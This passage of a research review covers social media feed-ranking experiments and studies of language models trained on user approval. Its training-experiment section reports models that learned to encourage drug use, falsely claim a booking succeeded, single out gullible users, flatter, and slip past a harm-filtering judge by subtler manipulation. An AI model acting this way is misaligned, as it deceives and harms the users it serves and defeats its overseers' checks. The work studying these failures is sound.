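Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. For example, the algorithm might show posts by conservative activists to someone who follows no political accounts, and she might follow some of those activists. If she later returns to the chronological feed, it will still include their posts. The data fit this explanation. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was also nine percentage points higher in their chronological feeds. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of account as before.

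The evidence on switching the algorithm on comes from a smaller group, about 1,200 people, and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for fewer than half of them. People who choose a chronological feed also tend to be older, better educated and keener on news than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a strong wish to be in control. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

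Neither switch changed affective polarization or well-being. A shift to the right, like a shift to the left, is not a harm in itself, so the experiment is better evidence that a feed can change opinions than that it leaves people worse off. The shift matters to the public interest because users did not ask for it and could not undo it by turning the algorithm off. The results do not show that X's owner intended it. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

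### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts in the feed. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X as it loaded and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

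The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use and then seven of altered feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test of showing fewer hostile posts and 529 were in a test of showing more. Each test had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
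| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American partisans have lost about two degrees in three years. A change of that size is still small on a 100-point scale, and the estimate for the first group is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The differences in anger and sadness appeared only while people were using the feed. When the researchers asked afterwards about the week as a whole, they found no significant difference.

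The two tests had effects of about the same size, although one changed the feed far more than the other. Hostile posts normally made up about 10.6% of what people saw. Cutting them by 91% removed nearly ten percentage points, while raising them by 23% added only about two and a half. Taken literally, the estimates imply that an added post had almost five times the effect of a removed one. The added posts agreed with the reader's politics and came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been fresher than the posts people were used to. But the ranges are so wide that the pattern could easily be chance.

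The experiment has the advantage of testing a specific cause. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But all the participants were partisans using X on a computer before an election, and at least 5% of each person's feed had to be political. Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond the following day. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called for longer studies on more platforms and in more countries.

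The definition of hostility is also open to dispute. Most people would agree that support for violence should count. But someone who thinks their party should stop compromising might reasonably object to a feed that treats their opposition to bipartisanship as a sign of hostility, even if that alone would not move a post down.

### Five rankers, three platforms, six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. They invited other researchers to submit alternative ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. From autumn 2024 until early 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five algorithms to each participant's feeds on all three platforms or left the feeds unchanged.

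Two of the rankers only reordered the existing feed. *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage. The other three added new posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones that went against expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, making up to 15% of the feed.

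In the table, an asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on all three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
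| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the rankers lowered the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The index combines the thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings for their own side and the other, normally about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees. This result is less certain than the one for the index, because a change this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

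The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues describe the change as reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, about half the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly a benefit.

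Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, as measured by a quiz, even with *Add News*. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars doubt that affective polarization does much to cause political violence or weaken support for democracy, so a small drop in polarization does not show progress on the other two.

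Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The questions covered whether they had made meaningful connections, learned anything useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Rankers that replaced posts may have removed some that people valued, but this wouldn't explain the decline for *Add News*, which didn't remove any. In the blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about the other side may simply be depressing, and says it never had the chance to test the rankers on users and improve them.

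The main weakness is how many people dropped out. The team had to contact more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who would keep the extension for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But people who keep a research tool on their computer for months may not react to a feed the way other users do.

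### Why some experiments find nothing

The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because the participants started under different conditions. Users in the Meta studies had spent years with ranked feeds before the researchers removed the ranking. If a ranked feed affects people by changing whom they follow, removing it later will not reveal that effect. The people who switched off X's algorithm had also already been using a ranked feed, and their opinions did not change either. An earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook in 2018 did reduce polarization, perhaps because closing an account also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

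The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed changes almost everything at once, including how old the posts are and how many come from news organisations. Some of those changes may calm people while others irritate them. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which showing people more posts from the other side reduced polarization and another in which it increased it. Both results make sense if the effect depends on whether the extra posts are thoughtful or insulting. Demoting insults is a more precise change, so its effect is easier to detect.

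In 2023, X's algorithm changed what people thought about Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine, but not how they felt about the two parties. Most adults have had feelings about Democrats and Republicans for decades, whereas an opinion about a new investigation may be only weeks old. An experiment that measured only feelings about the parties would have found no political effect.

Effects this small are also easy to miss. If researchers simply compared two equal groups at the end of an experiment, they would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed considerably fewer because they surveyed the same people before and after. A smaller study that finds no significant effect may therefore be consistent with the effect they found.

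A ten-day experiment can overstate the long-run effect by picking up irritation that would soon fade, or understate it because people don't have time to build up a new set of accounts to follow. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their six-month experiment probably comes closer to the long-run effect.

None of these experiments could show what would happen if a whole platform changed. The browser extensions worked only on computers, while most people scroll mainly on their phones. More importantly, everybody else's feed stayed the same. A participant with a calmer feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds had provoked them, and by politicians who had learned to write for the old formula, as Polish parties told Facebook they had done. Prosocial Ranking Challenge expects larger effects from a platform-wide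 change for these reasons. That seems likely at first, but creators would adapt to the new rules too. If a ranker rewards compassionate language, some creators will learn to use it to attack their opponents. The team is now helping to build similar feeds for users of Bluesky, a rival to X, which may give some idea of how creators respond.

### What a calmer feed costs the company

The evidence suggests that a less divisive feed sometimes loses the company business, usually a modest amount, and that engagement and the public interest therefore do not always conflict.

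In Stray and colleagues' main estimates, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site from their computers, so these changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Across the three platforms together, time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. The team does not know why the platforms differ.

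These main estimates may not describe all five rankers, since they match the separate figures for the two bridging rankers to within a thousandth of a minute. This may be because the other three started a month later and the statistical model found few people in the control group to compare them with. A plain average of the five separate results for X is a rise of only 0.13 minutes, because *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute. The title of the team's blog post is therefore fair for some rankers on some platforms, but a manager at Facebook could see a 7% loss in the same results.

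Accounts of the smaller experiment on X differ on whether engagement fell. In their 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change, though the share of posts that people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15% when hostile posts were moved down. A revised version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. According to The Decoder's report on this version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The most reasonable reading of both accounts is that engagement fell slightly.

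In the same experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds more widely, a feed that ranks by engagement will show more hostility mostly because it shows more politics, and a company could demote hostile political posts without losing much engagement. The audits of Twitter and X make this less certain, because they found that the algorithm favored angrier political posts even among those from accounts people followed.

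A feed is on what economists call the frontier between two goals if nobody can improve it on one without making it worse on the other. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* lowered polarization and increased time spent on X, which suggests that X's feed in 2024 was not on the frontier. Facebook's feed may have been closer to it. If so, the company would have had to choose between the two goals, and its documents from 2020 show what it tended to do when a change materially reduced interactions.

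The shared good can also conflict with the user's own experience, though this conflict gets less attention. The *Add News* ranker reduced polarization the most, but people's experience of the platforms got worse. A company that ranked by what users said they liked might reasonably drop it. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much with no clear loss in experience, so the conflict is not inevitable, though the experiment was too small to show that one ranker is better than the other.

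### Time people would rather not have spent

Lost minutes hurt the company, but they hurt users only if users valued them, and there is good evidence that many people use social media more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They paid some people to cut their use for a few weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their own future screen time.

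The people who had been paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The people given the tool for limiting their use also cut back substantially, without being paid. Someone already spending as long as they wanted on social media would have no reason to set a limit that bound them. The economists fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

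That figure is only approximate and depends on the model. It covers the apps as a whole, including notifications and endless scrolling, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. But if nearly a third of use is time that people wish they could give up, part of the 7% fall in time on Facebook may have benefited them. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point in theory with their model of the impulsive and the reflective self.

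The ranking experiments found no effect on well-being, but the rankers changed people's time on each site by about half a minute a day at most. That change is too small to show whether scrolling for too long is bad for people.

### Surveys and year-long holdouts

Companies already collect signals that could replace some of the engagement measures in their ranking formulas. Facebook has asked users whether a post is "good for the world", and YouTube has asked users to rate their experience that day. A platform can also score posts for quality, or look for approval from people who normally disagree. X uses such approval to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, and a leaked document shows that Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

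These signals are workable, and Moehring and colleagues conclude from the research that using them need reduce engagement only by a low to moderate amount. The greater difficulty is how companies decide which changes to keep. A large platform may run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting days or weeks. A change that makes people happier with the service may reduce their use at first and increase it only after many months, by which time the team has usually abandoned the change. Facebook's analytics team described such a case in 2022. When the company sent people fewer notifications, they used the app less at first, but over the following year the loss turned into a gain.

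Moehring and colleagues therefore want the law to require long-term holdout experiments. Each year a platform would choose a group of users and freeze their version of the service for at least twelve months while everyone else got updates. It would then publish how many people in each group were still using the platform after one, six and twelve months, what they said about it in surveys, and how the groups compared on harms such as poor well-being. The platform could update the frozen group's version only to prevent direct harm, such as suicide, and only if the update did not raise engagement or revenue.

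Companies already know how to do this. Twitter kept a group of its users on unpersonalised feeds for years, Meta kept a group of its own free of advertisements, and both published results. The proposal would make the practice regular and the results harder to hide. It would also require an outside auditor, because a company could make its updates look good by not retraining the models behind the frozen version and letting that feed get worse.

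The comparison would show whether a year's changes had helped, but not whether the feed was good at the start of the year. It would combine the effects of dozens or hundreds of changes, so a bad result wouldn't show which ones were responsible. The frozen group would also see posts by people writing for the updated feed, a problem that limits the browser experiments too.

The choice of measure matters most. Retention, the share of people who keep coming back, is a better measure than this week's clicks, but a platform that people return to out of habit will also score well on it. Surveys can help distinguish habit from satisfaction, provided the company also surveys people who have left.

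## Training experiments: what language models learn from user approval and competition

Auditors have to infer a feed's objective from what it shows, but researchers can train a language model on an objective they choose and compare its behaviour before and after. If nothing else differs, the training caused any change, so these experiments are good evidence of how an objective affects behaviour. They can't show which signals a company uses, and experiments with simulated users don't measure whether real people end up better or worse off.

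### Learning from simulated thumbs-ups

Much of this work goes back to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Its main experiments covered four kinds of conversation and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
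| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

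Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The training method, KTO, uses single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data because users seldom compare two replies to the same message. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and KTO then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The retrained model began the next round. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds.

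A model can be expected to learn behavior that every user rewards, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Most users rewarded good advice, and a few gullible or dependent ones rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. This also happened when the users' descriptions didn't say that they were gullible, so the model must have picked up other cues.

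Suppose, for simplicity, that 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it likes and get 100%. A company watching the average would see approval rise by two points and might take this for a small improvement.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

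Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed public safety data into every round of training, in some runs making it 75% of the data. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but scores on the standard tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was. Then, before each round, they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. This was harder for the judge to detect, and probably would be for a real customer too.

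In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter failed in a different way. The judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model learned from the borderline ones that got through and went on to produce worse ones. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before replying was no safeguard either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

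### Winning over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models writing for an audience rather than an individual user. El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

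For each item, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does this too, and also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed on new items against the models as they were before this training, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

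El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The table gives the underlying figures.

| Task | Contests the trained model won | Problem | Rate before | Rate after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
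| Elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means winning 56.3% of contests instead of 50%. The rises in harm are relative to the starting rate. In absolute terms, deceptive pitches rose by about 3 in every 1,000, election disinformation by 13 and social media disinformation by 31. The rise in social media disinformation is large by either measure, but the rise in deceptive pitches is small unless someone sends millions of pitches.

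The first two rows also combine figures from different training runs. For sales, both figures come from Llama, but the win rate is from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is from text feedback. For elections, the win rate comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. Taking both figures from the same run doesn't reverse either finding. Llama with text feedback won 55.9% of sales contests with the same 14.0% rise in deception, and 54.9% of election contests with 26.2% more disinformation.

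The social media row shows the most dramatic result, but it comes from a single run. When Llama had the same training, its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its engagement rose. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Deceptive marketing and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training for an audience's approval often increases harmful content, but which kind depends on the model and the audience.

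Most of the extra success did not come from deception that GPT-4o detected. Pitches from Llama trained with text feedback won 55.9% of their contests, 5.9 points more than half, and GPT-4o labeled 2.6% of the pitches deceptive. Even if all the deceptive pitches had won, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points, since half of them would be expected to win anyway. The rest came from better persuasion or from deception that GPT-4o missed. A seller could probably filter out false claims and keep most of the gain.

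Real people also found the trained model's product descriptions more persuasive, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou ran this test only for Llama's sales pitches.

The competition in this experiment was narrow, because the two versions in each training contest came from the same model. The experiment supports the first half of the theoretical argument about rival feeds, that rewarding whatever wins an audience can reward harmful content. It doesn't test the second half, that a company which held back would lose business. El and Zou did encounter restraint from one company, OpenAI, whose service for customising its models rejected their election training, but they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

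### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on approval can turn a mild bias among raters into a strong tendency for a model to agree with users. Suppose that before this training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because some of them share the mistake.

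The reward model has to reproduce those choices. By the formula that links scores to preferences, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, so agreement now earns more than correction. The company then trains the assistant to score highly without drifting too far from the original model. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the ideal result is:

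odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

Here β measures how hard the company pushes for reward. With these numbers, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Training pressure (β) | Chance that the assistant agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters were nearly indifferent to whether the assistant agreed with a false belief, but training still produced one that agrees 94% of the time. A model that is already sure of the facts is much safer. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time at the start, a pressure of 5 would raise that to less than 1%.

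This process may not start even when raters favour the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if raters favour the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, the average score gap between the two kinds of answer favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and had the reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model agreed more often on those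 questions and less often on the rest. Training on these scores can therefore correct some mistakes and reinforce others.

The human choices used to train reward models show a weaker bias toward agreement than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

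But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Companies have no pass-or-fail test for such claims, so the choice of raters may matter most there.

### Sycophancy that was there already

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of its tests measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

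| Model | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In these tests, nearly all the increase in sycophancy came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came from a final training stage that rewards checkable results rather than approval, which raised how often OLMo 3 shared users' opinions by 11.7 points.

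Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, which had already had preference training, wrote many of the example answers. The small models may therefore have learned some of their sycophancy by imitating models that had learned it from human approval. Nobody outside the companies that built the larger models can check this, because those companies don't publish the training records.

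Earlier studies had disagreed about when sycophancy appears, partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even before assistant training, every model shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from someone unreliable. The tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent before assistant training but appeared in every model afterwards. This second tendency is probably more worrying in a long conversation about a user's plans.

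An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Assistants that remember their users may need separate tests with memory turned on.

### Training methods that reduce sycophancy

When a reward model gives too many points for agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the assistant more sycophantic. In the example above, that penalty is 0.41 points, exactly enough to cancel the gap. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. The assistant would still agree 20% of the time, as it did at the start,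 which is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right about where most sycophancy comes from.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts: resisting pressure, keeping to the material provided, staying consistent, not agreeing too readily and getting the facts right. Rewarding accuracy as well as resistance makes sense because a model that contradicted everyone would also do well on a crude test of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell on every measure in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user hints at an answer, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

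According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal.

The grader can reintroduce the same problem if its instructions are careless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI graders whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a company that tells its grader to reward empathy should check whether the grader also rewards flattery.

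Other remedies change the examples a model learns from. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains models on invented questions whose right answers don't depend on the user's opinion. This training considerably reduced sycophancy on new questions. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to use such data early, when the model is still learning to imitate good answers.

### Real users, larger models and weaker signals

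The result may partly reflect how Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. But they argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which seems plausible.

Meta has since run a similar experiment on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model partly on the heart reactions people leave on Meta AI's messages. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then compared three weights for predicted hearts.

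| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

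Feedback from real users therefore does teach a model to seek approval at the expense of good service. The behavior it learned was silly rather than dangerous, which is some evidence that the simulations exaggerate the danger. But hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where bad advice may do the most harm, and the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues did not report whether the assistant treated vulnerable users differently.

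The objection about size is weaker. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harm in a 27-billion-parameter model, and Han and colleagues used an even larger one. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these. They may be better at recognising bad advice, but they are probably also better at identifying users who would welcome it.

Companies also mix approval with other rewards, whereas Williams and colleagues' basic set-up had no other reward to offset it. Han and colleagues' results suggest that giving approval a low weight limits the damage. Yet some companies aim directly at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with the stated goal of raising engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4%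 on a measure of how much active users engaged. Lange's claim that commercial assistants are trained to increase engagement is therefore true of at least one large product, though people use it more for companionship and entertainment than for advice.

The reward model scored one version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep the share of comparisons won below 65%. This limit stops the company from trusting a bad forecast of engagement, but it doesn't protect users if engagement itself is bad for them. Nie and colleagues' list of the most important response measures includes emojis, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, but not sycophancy.

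The GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI's own training made ChatGPT flatter its users, answers the objections about simulated users and small models. It only partly answers the objection about signal strength, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much weight the thumbs-up signal had. It also doesn't show whether a commercial model would single out susceptible users. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was so widespread, but a model that gave bad advice to one user in fifty could pass the same checks.

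## Studies of people who use conversational assistants

A sycophantic assistant harms its users only if using it makes them judge, act or feel worse. Researchers have looked for such harm in short experiments, in trials lasting several weeks and in records of real conversations. A short experiment can isolate the effect of a flattering reply, but it usually ends before anyone has acted on the advice. Longer trials can measure loneliness and friendships, though participants often choose how much they use the assistant. Company records cover millions of conversations but rarely show what the user did next.

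### Advice about a quarrel

On one Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the behaviour in 47% of statements describing lies, forgery and other harmful acts.

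Across general requests for advice and the Reddit disputes, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For the general requests, the rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned, which for the typical model was 885 of 3,027. The typical model therefore took no clear side in most of its replies to these requests, but when models did take a side, they usually took the user's.

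Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either backed or criticised them. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, after a supportive reply than after a critical one.

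| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, but still clear after a single conversation. Participants also rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher for quality and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't make it less persuasive.

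The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether support made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as support. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels, so some people who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The two teams measured different things, but this suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. An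 assistant that tells people when they are wrong is still a feasible alternative, and probably a better one for someone who owes an apology.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had Americans discuss personal problems with an assistant 12 times over three weeks. The topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, were ones where agreement could do damage. The researchers used GPT-4o throughout but set it to agree with some participants, stay neutral with others and challenge the rest. The trial included 1,364 people, counting a further group that had no assistant.

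Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the agreeable assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The agreeable assistant's users spent just as much time with others, and their mood was no worse. Three of the four main outcomes the team had named in advance showed no significant difference: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The agreeable assistant narrowed the fourth, people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI, by 0.37 points out of 7. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

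The researchers also let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable assistant. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick their assistant's personality will therefore probably not get rid of sycophancy.

### A month of conversation

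*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known longer trial, by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

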